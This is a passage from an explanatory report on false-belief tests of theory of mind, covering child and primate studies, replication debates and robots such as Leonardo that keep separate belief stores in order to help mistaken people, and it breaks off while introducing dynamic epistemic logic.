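# False-Belief Reasoning in Artificial Agents: From Passing Tests to Making Decisions

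## What is a false-belief test?

A false belief is a belief that does not match the world, such as thinking that a car is still in the street after someone has towed it away. People constantly reason about each other's false beliefs. For example, they might predict that a friend will go to a restaurant that closed last month because she thinks it is still open, and call to warn her. Psychologists treat this as one part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to agents and to predict behaviour from them. Since the early 1980s they have tested it with short scenes in which a character is mistaken and the subject has to predict, report or respond to the mistake. A scene counts as a false-belief test only if the subject cannot solve it without reasoning about the false belief. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence later used the same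 scenes to test machines. In this report, the modelling agent is the one that does the reasoning, and the modelled agent is the one whose beliefs are at issue. Either can be a person or a machine.

### Sally, Anne and Maxi

The best-known test uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back for her marble, the tester asks the child where she will look. The child passes by answering "in the basket", where Sally left it, rather than "in the box", where it really is.

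The test works only if Anne moves the marble. If she left it in the basket, Sally would look there, and a child could predict this either by thinking about what Sally believes or by naming the marble's location. A correct answer would not show which method the child used. The two methods give different answers only when Sally's belief is false. Bloom and German (2000) credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, with pointing out in 1978 that an observer can often predict what someone will do from the actual state of the world, without understanding that person's mind.

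Dennett was responding to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind and reported that chimpanzees can learn to infer a human's intention. Psychologists then asked the same question about children, and Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, introduced the form of the test still used today. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. Children aged three to nine watched two such stories and pointed to the place where the owner would look on returning. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine.

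The Sally-Anne test came two years later, from London. Frith has recalled designing it with her doctoral student Simon Baron-Cohen, who ran the experiment, and Alan Leslie, who supplied the theory that pretend play is the first appearance of theory of mind. Autistic children seldom play pretend games, so the researchers expected them to have trouble with beliefs too. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, tested 20 autistic children with an average age of nearly twelve, 14 children with Down's syndrome who were about eleven, and 27 other children of about four and a half. Besides the question about Sally, each child had to say where the marble really was and where it had been at the start. Every child answered both correctly, so nobody failed through losing track of the story. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 young children passed,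 as did 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children passed, although their mental age was higher than that of the other groups. The 16 who failed all pointed to the marble's real location.

The belief question may have been harder than the two control questions. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990 and autism researchers soon adopted. Sally takes a Polaroid of the marble in its first place, Anne moves the marble, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, just as Sally's belief is, but no mind is involved. Autistic children mostly answered correctly, which suggests that they had difficulty with beliefs and not with outdated information in general.

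The age pattern is very stable. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) cites a 2001 meta-analysis in which fewer than a fifth of children passed at two and a half, about half passed at three and a half, and performance kept rising with age.

### Other forms of the test

In the Maxi and Sally tests, an object is moved from one place to another. In the unexpected-contents test, which Perner and colleagues introduced in 1987, the experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and opens it to reveal a pencil. The experimenter then asks what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened, and what a friend who has not looked inside will say is in it. The experimenters hoped that this simpler task would suit three-year-olds, but three-year-olds tend to answer "a pencil" to both questions, so they are wrong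 about their own earlier belief as well as the friend's.

These tests concern first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about another agent's belief. Suppose that Sally looks back through the window as she leaves and sees Anne move the marble to the box, but Anne doesn't notice her looking. Sally now knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket because Anne wrongly believes that Sally thinks it is still there. Children usually begin to answer such questions correctly between six and seven, according to *Theory of mind* (Byom and Mutlu, 2013), about two years after first-order ones.

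These tests require a good deal of language, so a child might understand what Sally believes and still answer the question incorrectly. Wendy Clements and Perner found a hint of this in 1994. Children between three and four and a half looked towards the place where a character wrongly believed an object to be, yet more than half named the wrong place when asked. Researchers therefore built tests that need no words.

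One kind of false-belief test measures how long infants look at an event. In a 2005 study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 15-month-olds watched a person hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes while the person was watching and sometimes not. The person then reached into one box and stopped. When she hadn't seen the toy move, infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held it, as though they had expected her to reach into the original one.

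Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra suspected that infants could do this by registering that the person was ignorant, without attributing a particular mistaken belief to her. Their 2007 test recorded where two-year-olds looked before anybody acted. A puppet bear hid a ball in one of two boxes while an actor watched. After the actor turned away, the bear removed the ball from the scene so that its real location couldn't attract the child's gaze. When the actor turned back, the children looked towards the box where she had last seen the ball. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues adapted the method for great apes, showing them films in which a person searches for a rival in an ape costume who has slipped away unseen. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans tended to look first at the hiding place where the person wrongly believed the rival to be. Before that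 study, the firmer evidence from primates had been for the simpler ability to tell an agent who knows from one who doesn't.

In helping tasks, the subject has to act. David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello published the first influential one in 2009, and *Actions do not speak louder than words* (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works. An adult puts a toy in one of two boxes, and someone moves it to the other while the adult is either present or absent. The adult then struggles to open the empty box, and the experimenter encourages an 18-month-old to help. If the adult saw the move, she presumably wants the empty box for some other reason, and infants tended to go to it. If she missed the move, she presumably wants the toy, and infants more often opened the box that held it. But the infants' help may not have depended on her false belief. Beate Priewasser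 and colleagues had the adult struggle with a third box that had never held anything, so a false belief about the toy's location could not explain her struggle, and infants still fetched the toy from its real place.

### How the infant findings have fared

For about a decade, these results looked like coherent evidence that children track false beliefs long before they can talk about them. That changed when other laboratories tried to repeat the experiments.

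The gaze tests have done worst. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis and colleagues, 2021) tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films, and two of the original researchers took part. Even in the warm-up trials, where the actor had no false belief, only about half of the children looked to the place where she was about to reach. If a film does not get children to anticipate an action, it can't reveal what they think about the belief behind it, so this result counts more against the method than against the children's ability to understand beliefs. Kaltefleiter (2022) followed 185 children with a different gaze test at ages two, three and four. When the two false-belief conditions were scored together, the children did not look in line with the character's belief at any age. They were above chance in one condition and below it in the other.

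Results from the other wordless methods are mixed. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave four measures to 66 two-year-olds. The gaze and interaction tasks did not replicate, while looking time and pupil size showed some sensitivity to whether an action fitted the character's belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) repeated looking-time studies and again found that infants were sensitive to ignorance, but did not reproduce the evidence for false belief, which is consistent with Southgate's original worry. The 2009 helping task has replicated at least in part. A related task, in which an adult asks for an object without knowing that somebody has swapped it for another, has not replicated. Wenzel and colleagues ran it with twice the original number of 17-month-olds, as well as older children and adults, and only the adults showed any sign of using the speaker's false belief.

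Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate have defended the early findings and questioned how serious the failures to replicate them are. Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) replied that the three underestimate the problem, and that it remains an open question whether infants have a rich theory of mind. Zimmer also cites a survey of 65 published and unpublished studies in which failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

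The largest attempt to settle the matter is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes researchers from both the original studies and the failed replications. It began with something simpler than false belief, the difference between knowing and not knowing. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports on 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In the films, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a forked tunnel, hides in a box at one exit, then switches to the box at the other. The bear either watches the switch or is out of the room for the whole episode. Then the bear enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds while an eye-tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer is watching.

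Adults behaved as predicted. By the estimates in the full manuscript, which Zimmer's dissertation reprints, they gave the mouse's exit about 58% of their looking time when the bear knew where the mouse was and about 38% when it didn't. For toddlers the figures were roughly 56% and 66%, the opposite of the predicted pattern. Nobody has a good explanation, but toddlers may simply have been following the mouse, since, unlike adults, they didn't glance back and forth between bear and mouse more often when the bear was there to see the switch. The team warns against concluding that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance, because other methods suggest that they can and because the films were more complicated than this comparison needed. Drawing on ten years of such projects, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that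 a larger sample makes a group result more certain but can't show whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

Positive results still appear. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found that toddlers judge agents by what they meant to do, even when a false belief about a toy's location kept the action from turning out well. In *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* (2025), 34 neurotypical children looked to the correct side more than chance on false-belief trials. They did not do so on true-belief trials, which should have been easier, so their success is hard to interpret. The evidence from spoken tests is solid from about age four, but the case for infants is unproven, and the ManyBabies team has yet to run the false-belief version of its films.

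### Sally's marble as a decision problem

Researchers who build artificial agents describe Sally's situation in the terms of decision theory. The only state of the world that matters to her is whether the marble is in the basket or the box. She sees the room only while she is in it, so Anne can move the marble without Sally seeing. This is called partial observability, which means that an agent sees only part of the state of the world.

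Because Sally can't always see the state, she needs a belief about it. Here a belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible state, that add up to one. When she returns, Sally might give the basket 95% and the box 5%, since marbles rarely move by themselves. If she had heard Anne giggling through the door, she might give them 60% and 40%. Her belief is false, in the everyday sense, when she gives most of the probability to a state that isn't the real one. If she split the probability evenly, she would be ignorant rather than mistaken, and might try either container instead of going to the basket.

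A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Sally's policy might be to open the container she thinks is more likely to hold the marble. When Anne moves the marble, she changes the state but not Sally's belief or policy, so a good policy that would have found the marble before the move now leads Sally to an empty basket.

A reward function represents Sally's goal by assigning a number to states or actions, and designers build or train an agent to make the total over time as large as possible. Suppose Sally gets ten points for having the marble in her hand and loses one for each container she opens. She would end with nine points by going straight to the box and eight by trying the basket first. She tries the basket first because she thinks the marble is there, which is the right choice given her belief, even though her score depends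 on where the marble really is. An onlooker who knows the marble is in the box, and assumes Sally knows it too, will conclude from her choice alone that she wanted to open an empty basket.

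## What does it take to represent another agent as mistaken?

An onlooker who concludes that Sally wanted an empty basket has treated his own knowledge of the marble's location as if it were hers. To avoid this error, an agent needs a record of what Sally believes about the world, separate from its own. It must update this record only with what Sally could perceive or infer, and use it, together with her goal, to predict what she will do. These requirements concern what the agent computes, so it could meet them with neurons, a hand-written program or a trained network.

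### Ways to get Sally wrong

Suppose a robot watches Sally leave and Anne move the marble from the basket to the box. If the robot keeps only one record of where things are, it updates the marble's location and expects Sally to go to the box. Most three-year-olds make the same mistake. *Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* describes a theory by Josef Perner and colleagues of how older children and adults avoid it. In this theory, a person keeps a mental file of what she knows about an object, and usually copies it to make a "vicarious file" for what somebody else thinks about the same object.

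The robot's record of Sally's beliefs is useful only if it changes at the right times. If the robot enters Anne's moving of the marble in both this record and its own record of the world, the two will match, and it will wrongly predict that Sally will look in the box. If it stops updating Sally's record when she leaves, it will pass the standard test but miss anything she learns later, for instance by looking back through the window. The robot also has to account for what Sally can infer. If she returns to find her basket upside down, she will guess that the marble has gone, although she never saw anyone take it.

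A robot can also get Sally's belief right and still predict her behaviour from the marble's real location. If someone asked where she thinks the marble is, it would answer "in the basket", but then wait for her beside the box. To predict where she will go, the robot also needs to know her goal, since her belief about the marble is little help if she has come back for her coat.

The robot also has to distinguish a false belief from ignorance. If Sally has no idea where the marble is, she might open either container first, but if she is mistaken about where it is, the robot can predict which one she will open. A robot that records only whether Sally knows where the marble is would treat the two cases alike.

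### Why Dennett chose false beliefs

In Premack and Woodruff's study, a chimpanzee named Sarah watched films of a person with a problem, such as food out of reach, and picked a photograph of the solution. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the person was trying to do. As The Open University explains, several philosophers independently noticed that Sarah might instead have solved the problem herself and chosen her own solution.

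*Beliefs about Beliefs* (Dennett, 1978) was one of several papers to propose testing whether an observer can predict the actions of an agent with a false belief. When the agent's belief is true, the observer can predict correctly by solving the agent's problem itself, but that method gives the wrong prediction when the belief is false. Ignorance makes a weaker test, because an observer can expect an agent to fail to find an object simply because the agent was absent when it was hidden, without attributing any view of the world to the agent. Even a correct prediction about a false belief only rules out the explanation that the observer relied on its own solution, and doesn't prove that the observer is thinking about a belief.

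Dennett's example was of children watching a Punch and Judy show, not answering questions. Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, who he thinks is inside. The children know that she has slipped out, and they squeal with delight before anything has happened to Punch. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) turned this into an experiment in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*. A puppet returned to a box whose contents another puppet had spoiled, and raters who could not see the show looked for signs of tension in the children's faces and bodies, such as a bitten lip.

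In the first experiment, 16 children showed tension in 53% of trials when the puppet had a false belief, compared with 9% when she was ignorant. Another 16 showed tension about as often when the puppet had watched the damage (28%) as when she had missed it (31%), which is a problem if tension is supposed to show that children recognize her false belief. The culprit had acted out of malice, so the children may have felt sorry for the victim whatever she knew. Moll and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 new children and made the damage accidental. In one group, tension appeared in 44% of false-belief trials and 6% of true-belief trials; in the other, it appeared in 41% of false-belief trials and 9% of ignorance trials. The groups were small, and the "ignorant" puppet had heard from a friend what was in the box, so she had a vaguer expectation rather than none. Still, the children reacted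 differently to error than to either knowledge or ignorance, as Dennett had hoped to see.

### Could a rule about behaviour do the same job?

An observer could pass the Sally-Anne test without any reference to what Sally believes, by applying the rule that agents search for an object where they last saw it. The rule doesn't even have to refer to seeing, because "saw it" can be replaced with "faced it with open eyes and nothing in between."

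The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues raised an objection to research on chimpanzees that the philosopher Robert Lurz named the logical problem. Nobody can observe a mental state directly, so a mind reader has to infer it from an observable situation and then infer behaviour from the mental state. But an animal that knows both steps also knows that the situation leads to the behaviour, so it could make the same prediction without considering the mental state. On this view, the usual experiments can't provide evidence of mind reading even in principle, because any result that mind reading would explain can also be explained without it.

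Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, replies that this argument proves too much. Adult humans can't observe mental states directly either, so the shortcut is available for them as well. The same reasoning would leave physicists with no evidence for electrons, since any scientific theory that links observations through something unobservable could be replaced by a rule that links them directly.

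She argues that researchers should look at many experiments together. Chimpanzees treat a competitor as unable to see food when her eyes are closed, she faces away, or a barrier blocks her view. These situations share no obvious visible feature, but in all of them the competitor can't see the food. A sceptic can write a behaviour rule for each one, but usually only after the result is in. The same applies to false beliefs. The rule about where agents last saw an object doesn't cover the tube of Smarties with a pencil inside. That case needs another rule, about familiar packaging, and a case where Anne lies to Sally needs yet another. I find this a convincing reply to the claim that evidence is impossible, but it leaves open how much evidence there is for any particular animal or machine.

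Some researchers have looked for cases in which the subject has no behaviour rule to draw on. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed giving the subject an experience of its own, such as wearing goggles that turn out to be clear or opaque, and then testing whether it uses that experience to work out what somebody else can see. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) built this into a false-belief test. Two groups of apes handled barriers that looked identical from a distance, but one group's barrier was see-through close up and the other's was opaque. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an actor sees an object go into a box and then hides behind such a barrier while somebody moves the object. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked towards the box where the actor had last seen the object.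 The actor's behaviour was the same for both groups, so it could not have produced the difference.

Results in other species are mixed. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a failure. According to *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, ravens generalised from their own experience of a peephole to what an unseen rival might see through it, but didn't account for the limited view from a particular hole.

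Sceptics can still object that an ape might learn from the opaque barrier only that it blocks a line of gaze, and then apply a rule about lines of gaze. Lurz therefore designed tests in which an object looks like something it isn't, so that the subject has to predict another agent's behaviour from how the object appears to that agent. He doesn't expect one experiment to exclude every behaviour rule. According to a review of his book in American Scientist, he wants to compare a specific claim about mind reading with the specific rule that would replace it. Another weakness of the ape study is its reliance on anticipatory looking, the method that has replicated worst in children.

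### Tracking beliefs without representing them

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, introduce a position between behaviour rules and full belief reasoning. They compare it to avoiding toxic food. Someone with no concept of a toxin can often do this by avoiding food that smells foul, so she tracks toxicity by representing odour. They ask whether an agent could track beliefs in the same way, by representing something simpler.

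They build up the simpler thing in four steps, starting from an observer who understands only movements:

- The observer groups movements into actions directed at goals.
- It notes which objects an agent *encounters*. These are roughly the objects that are near enough, well enough lit and not behind a barrier. It assumes that an agent can't pursue an object it has never encountered.
- It notes where the agent *registers* each object, which is the place where the agent last encountered it. A registration is correct if the object is still there, and the observer expects the agent to succeed only if it is.
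- It expects the agent to act as if the object were where the agent registers it.

An experiment with chimpanzees by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello shows what the steps add. A low-ranking chimpanzee watched someone hide food that a dominant rival might take. The low-ranking animal went for the food more often when the rival had seen nothing than when the rival had watched, and encounters are enough to explain this. It also went for the food more often when the rival had seen the food in its first place but missed a later move. Explaining that result requires registrations, because the rival had encountered the food. An observer at the third step can predict only that the rival will fail, while an observer at the fourth can also predict that she will go to the old place.

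A system that tracks registrations can predict that Sally will go to the basket, because she registers the marble there. The same system would give the results of Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time study. Butterfill and Apperly allow that registrations could also cover properties other than an object's location, so such a system might pass an unexpected-contents test too.

A system that tracks only registrations should fail where a mistake depends on how an agent thinks of an object. Suppose Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is also called Samantha. He may not believe that Samantha is in Baltimore. But a registration relates Mitch to the person herself, whatever he calls her, so if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there. The system therefore can't explain why he looks for Samantha elsewhere. It should also fail second-order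 tests, such as the one in which Sally secretly watches Anne through the window, because one registration can't contain another.

Butterfill and Apperly proposed testing infants with a puppet that looks like one person from one side and another person from the other. The evidence since then is divided. In *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, 14-month-olds who understood that an object could have two identities searched a box for longer or shorter depending on what another person believed about the object's identity. This counts against the idea that infants have only registrations. An earlier helping study had found no such understanding in toddlers. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, are more skeptical and attribute early success to unconscious knowledge of social regularities. They think children can't deliberately take up another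 person's perspective until about four.

Whether or not infants track registrations, it is natural to describe some robots as doing so. A robot that works among people usually stores the position of each object and can calculate whether a person has a clear view of it. If it also stores where each object was when each person last had it in view, it has a table of registrations. That table meets all three requirements in a limited form and takes little computation to maintain. It has the limits that Butterfill and Apperly describe. For example, suppose Sally sees the red side of a mug one day and its blue side another day, and thinks there are two mugs. A robot that gives each object a single identifying number can't record that belief.

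Passing a false-belief test is evidence about what a machine represents, but it doesn't settle whether the machine has experiences. Halina and the sceptics she answers agree that an agent reads minds if it produces and uses an internal variable that varies reliably with another agent's cognitive state. This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything. A robot's table of registrations could meet it in simple cases, and so could whatever goes on in a child who thinks about Sally. A machine that feels nothing might therefore give the same answer as the child, "in the basket", so the answer alone can't show whether an agent has feelings.

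### Theory or simulation?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people predict someone's actions from her beliefs and goals. Theory theorists think people apply general knowledge about how minds work, while simulation theorists think people imagine themselves in the other person's place and see what they would do. A robot could be designed to make these predictions in either way.

In a theory-based design, the robot has an explicit model of how other agents choose. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, give one for a player who collects keys to reach a gem. The probability that an agent takes action *a* is

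P(a | b, g) = exp(−β · C(a, b, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(a′, b, g))

where *g* is the agent's goal and *b* is the world as the agent believes it to be. *C* is the cost of the best plan that starts with the action, and the sum covers every action *a′* open to the agent. The number *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the cheapest plan. For Sally, let the cost be the number of containers she opens. She believes the marble is in the basket, so by her lights starting with the basket costs 1 and starting with the box costs 2. If *β* is 2, the formula gives an 88% chance that she opens the basket first. A robot that put the marble's real location in place of *b* would get 12%.

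Ying and colleagues showed 100 people animations of the player and asked how likely it was that he believed, say, that box 1 held a red key. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs, compared with 0.19 for a version that ignored the player's actions. But the player always knew where everything was, so the model never needed a separate rule for updating his beliefs. To represent Sally's false belief, it would have to make *b* depend on what she had seen.

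In a simulation-based design, the robot has no separate model of how people choose. It predicts what Sally will do by running its own programs for forming beliefs and making plans on what she has seen instead of what it has seen. The robot Leonardo worked this way. The design saves work, and any improvement in the robot's planning also improves its predictions. But the robot treats people as if they think the way it does, so if it never forgets where it put something, it won't predict that Sally will forget. It also has to keep its own knowledge of the marble out of the simulation, which again requires separate records. A theory can include forgetting, but someone has to write it in or train a system to learn such patterns from examples, as with the network ToMnet.

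The evidence from children is of limited use to engineers, but one finding points to a difference between the designs. Perner (1994) described five- and six-year-olds whose first answer about a character, John, showed that they had the right inputs for simulating him. But they tended to think John would say he didn't know where the chocolates were. Perner argued that a child simulating John should have got this right too. Robert Gordon, who defends simulation, replied that the argument assumes children can introspect on the result, which his account does not assume. Engineers don't have to take sides. A robot could use its own route planner to predict how Sally will cross the room, and an explicit model to represent what she knows.

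### Is it the right thing to measure?

By 2000 the false-belief test had become psychologists' usual measure of theory of mind. Bloom and German argued for abandoning it in that role, partly because passing takes more than theory of mind. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail similar tasks that involve no beliefs, such as Zaitchik's photograph task. In another, they see a marble go into a box, a screen hides the scene, and the experimenter moves a second marble from box to basket in a replica in front of the screen. When asked where the marble behind the screen is, they give the wrong location. Older autistic children pass both tasks, but since three-year-olds fail them, a three-year-old's failure on the false-belief test may have nothing to do with beliefs.

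Theory of mind includes much more than reasoning about false beliefs. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent wasn't in the room when somebody put it there. Children of that age also pretend, and they imitate what an adult was trying to do even when the adult failed. Typical three-year-olds and older autistic children can get the same score on the Sally-Anne test, yet they differ greatly in how they deal with other people.

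Bloom and German still thought that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. A pass by a machine calls for more caution, because a programmer can hard-code the answer to one story in a few lines, and a trained model's training data may include the story. Variations of the story that the builder did not plan for are more informative.

The roboticist Malte Jung objects more broadly, in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), that his field took over a spectator's view of understanding along with the false-belief test. In the test, a child watches Sally and works out what she thinks without ever interacting with her. He thinks robotics likewise treats behaviour as a code for hidden states that a passive observer can decipher. He argues that people mostly settle what an action means by responding to each other. For example, a raised hand in a corridor becomes a greeting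 when the other person takes it as one. He therefore wants robots to learn to keep an interaction going, treat their own actions partly as probes, and repair misunderstandings as they arise. He expects robots that rely on theory of mind to reach a plateau, though he doesn't want to discard it.

The objection that the subject is only a spectator applies more to the Sally-Anne test than to false-belief tests as a whole. In helping tasks, the subject has to do something for the mistaken person. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017) reports that apes as a group passed one of these tasks, which infants also pass. Helping tasks have their own problems, since infants may help for reasons unrelated to the adult's belief.

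Jung's examples of success without mental states are also open to question. One is a self-driving car that plans around its effect on human drivers. The car predicts a driver's actions by assuming that the driver maximises a reward function, which engineers estimated from recorded driving, so it does model something about what the driver wants. Another example is language models, which Jung describes as merely predicting a plausible next action. But a system trained only to predict may still learn to represent beliefs if doing so improves its predictions.

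His account works best for greetings and other actions whose meaning depends on the response. The marble is in the box no matter how Sally and the robot respond to each other. A robot that relies on her reactions will learn of her mistake only when she opens the empty basket, too late to save her the trip.

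## How did robots pass the tests?

To save Sally the trip, a robot has to infer her belief from its own sensor data and then use it to help her. In the earliest work, from 2002, the roboticist Brian Scassellati discussed how a humanoid robot might follow either of two theories of how children come to understand minds, Alan Leslie's or Simon Baron-Cohen's. Leslie and Baron-Cohen had both worked on the Sally-Anne test. Scassellati implemented a few basic skills, such as finding faces and eyes and telling animate things from inanimate ones, but left beliefs for later.

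By the end of the decade, Leonardo, a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could help people who were mistaken. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) explains how. Leonardo is the robot mentioned earlier that works by simulation.

### Two stores of beliefs

At each moment, Leonardo's sensors produce a set of observations, such as a red button and a light at the same spot. A program groups the observations that seem to come from one object and merges them with what it has already stored about that object. The robot therefore has one entry for each object, with a history of the object's position, colour and other properties. It can keep an entry when the object is out of sight, so it still has a location for some cookies after someone has shut them in a box.

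To model a person, Leonardo runs the same program again on different input. If *O* is the set of observations the robot has just received, the person's copy of the program receives only

O′ = { P(o) : o ∈ O and V(o) = 1 }

Here *V* is a visibility filter that equals 1 if the person can see the observed thing and 0 if she can't. The robot calculates *V* by projecting a cone from the person in the direction she is facing and excluding anything hidden behind an obstacle that the robot has detected. *P* converts positions from the robot's viewpoint to hers. The robot puts the observations that pass the filter in a separate store for that person, in the same format as its own.

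Suppose a woman watches someone put cookies in box A and chips in box B, then leaves while both boxes are open. While she is away, somebody swaps the snacks and closes the lids. Leonardo updates its own store but not the one it keeps for her, because none of these changes pass the filter. When she returns, she can see that the boxes are closed, so Leonardo adds this to her store. She can't see inside them, so her store still has the cookies in box A.

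The robot needs to know where she last saw the cookies. A single store with each object tagged as visible or invisible to her would have been simpler, but the tag would only show that the cookies are out of her sight now.

The filter is a rough approximation because it counts everything in the cone as seen, although people often overlook things right in front of them. Her store also changes only through what she sees, not through what she might infer from it.

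### From a belief to an offer of help

Leonardo's knowledge of tasks consists of schemas, each linking an action to the conditions it requires and the result it should produce. For instance, grasping the cookies requires a clear path to them. Opening the box clears the path, but someone must unlock it first. When the robot has a goal of its own, it works back from that goal through the schemas until it finds an action it can perform now. To interpret a person, it works forward through the schemas, from the person's action to their goal.

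Suppose the woman reaches for the lock on box A. Leonardo maps her movement onto its own joints, using a correspondence it learned earlier from a person who copied its poses, and matches the movement to one of its own ways of reaching. It then searches her store for a suitable object near her hand and finds the lock. A rule pairs a lock with the box whose hasp is within 20 centimetres of it, so the robot infers that she is probably trying to open box A. Her store lists cookies in that box, so the robot concludes that she wants cookies. Using its own store, it would have concluded that she wanted chips. It stops when the next step is ambiguous, for example when a box contains two things and she might want either.

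To plan its help, Leonardo switches to its own store, which records the cookies as being in box B. It then works backward to an action that would get her the cookies, such as unlocking box B or releasing a matching packet from a dispenser. Leonardo would bring her the wrong snack if it used only its own store, and it would help her open the wrong box if it used only hers.

### Four tasks for people and a robot

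Breazeal and colleagues tested this with scenes like Sally and Anne's, but they watched what the helper did instead of asking a question. In each task, a team member played a partner who was trying to open a locked box to get cookies or chips.

In task 1 the partner had seen everything and went to the right box. In task 2 the experimenter swapped the snacks while the partner was out of the room. Task 3 added padlocks and a third box, C, which held the key to box B. The partner again missed the swap and started trying to open box C. The helper had to infer that he wanted the key so he could open box B, where he thought the chips were.

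In Task 4, one partner missed the swap and another watched it. Later, each came in alone and tried to open box A. The first wanted the cookies that used to be there (4a), while the second wanted the chips that were there now (4b). Since both did the same thing, a helper who looked only at their actions would misjudge what one of them wanted.

Twenty people from the university, aged 18 to 65, took the helper's role. They could not talk, but they had a spare packet of each snack and could hand over one. They had 30 to 45 seconds, because the partner tried the lock's combinations in order from zero and the code was always 21. Leonardo can't pick up a packet, so it had a remote control that opened either of two small boxes near the partner, one with cookies and one with chips. In another condition it had no remote control and could only point.

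| Task | What the partner knew | People who gave the right snack, out of 20 | What Leonardo did when it could only point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saw everything | 16 | Nothing, since the partner was at the right box |
| 2 | Missed the swap | 14 | Pointed to where the snack really was |
| 3 | Missed the swap and was looking for a key | 13 | Pointed to the key that would open the right box |
| 4a | Missed the swap, which another partner saw | 14 | Pointed to where the snack really was |
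| 4b | Saw the swap | 13 | Nothing, since the partner was at the right box |

Leonardo used the remote control to open the correct small box in all five cases. A robot with only one store would also have succeeded in tasks 1 and 4b, where the partner was right, but would have offered the wrong snack in the other three.

People were slightly more helpful than their numbers suggest. In task 3, for example, five of those who did not hand over the chips pointed to the right padlocked box or its key, which was almost as useful. Still, two people gave the wrong snack in task 1, three in task 2 and four in task 4b. Several said they had trouble remembering where things were and who believed what.

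I don't think this makes Leonardo better than people at reasoning about beliefs. It did not forget which snack was where, and perception was easy because ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the objects and on the partners' headbands and gloves with millimetre accuracy. The researchers had also written the schemas for unlocking and opening boxes and given the robot the goal of helping, whereas the people had to work out what sort of help was wanted. The published results describe what the robot did in each task, but not how often it would succeed over many attempts.

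The tasks do support the design. Leonardo had no rule for swapped snacks or for a partner who returns to the room. It gave suitable help because it stored its own beliefs separately from its partner's and used each set at the right point. The same design let a simulated version of the robot learn from a teacher whose view was partly blocked.

### One store per person, and its limit

*Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology* (Arkoudas and Bringsjord, 2008) used a related design to build virtual characters that could solve first-order false-belief tasks. The characters reason with the event calculus, a logic for working out which events make something true and how long it stays true. This makes the reasoning explicit, but virtual characters don't have to recognise events through a camera.

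In *A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities*, Milliez, Warnier and colleagues (2014) gave a robot a richer description of space. Their component, SPARK, turns the geometry of a room into facts that a planning or dialogue program can use, such as which objects are next to each other and what each person can see or reach. It also tracks what each agent believes, which let the robot pass the Sally-Anne test.

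A store for Sally holds what she thinks about the marble. To represent what she thinks Anne thinks, the designer has to put another store inside it, and each further level of belief needs another store inside the last. In 2020, Dissing and Bolander noted in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that such nesting could work in principle up to a fixed depth, but that all the earlier systems they surveyed had stopped at first-order beliefs. They gave Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, a representation with no fixed limit on depth.

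### Beliefs as arrows between worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic represents a situation as a set of possible worlds. Each world is a list of facts, such as "the red cube is in box 1", and one of them is the actual world. Each agent also has arrows between worlds, which logicians call her accessibility relation. If Sally has an arrow from world *w* to world *v*, then in *w* she considers it possible that *v* is the real one. The definition of belief follows from this:

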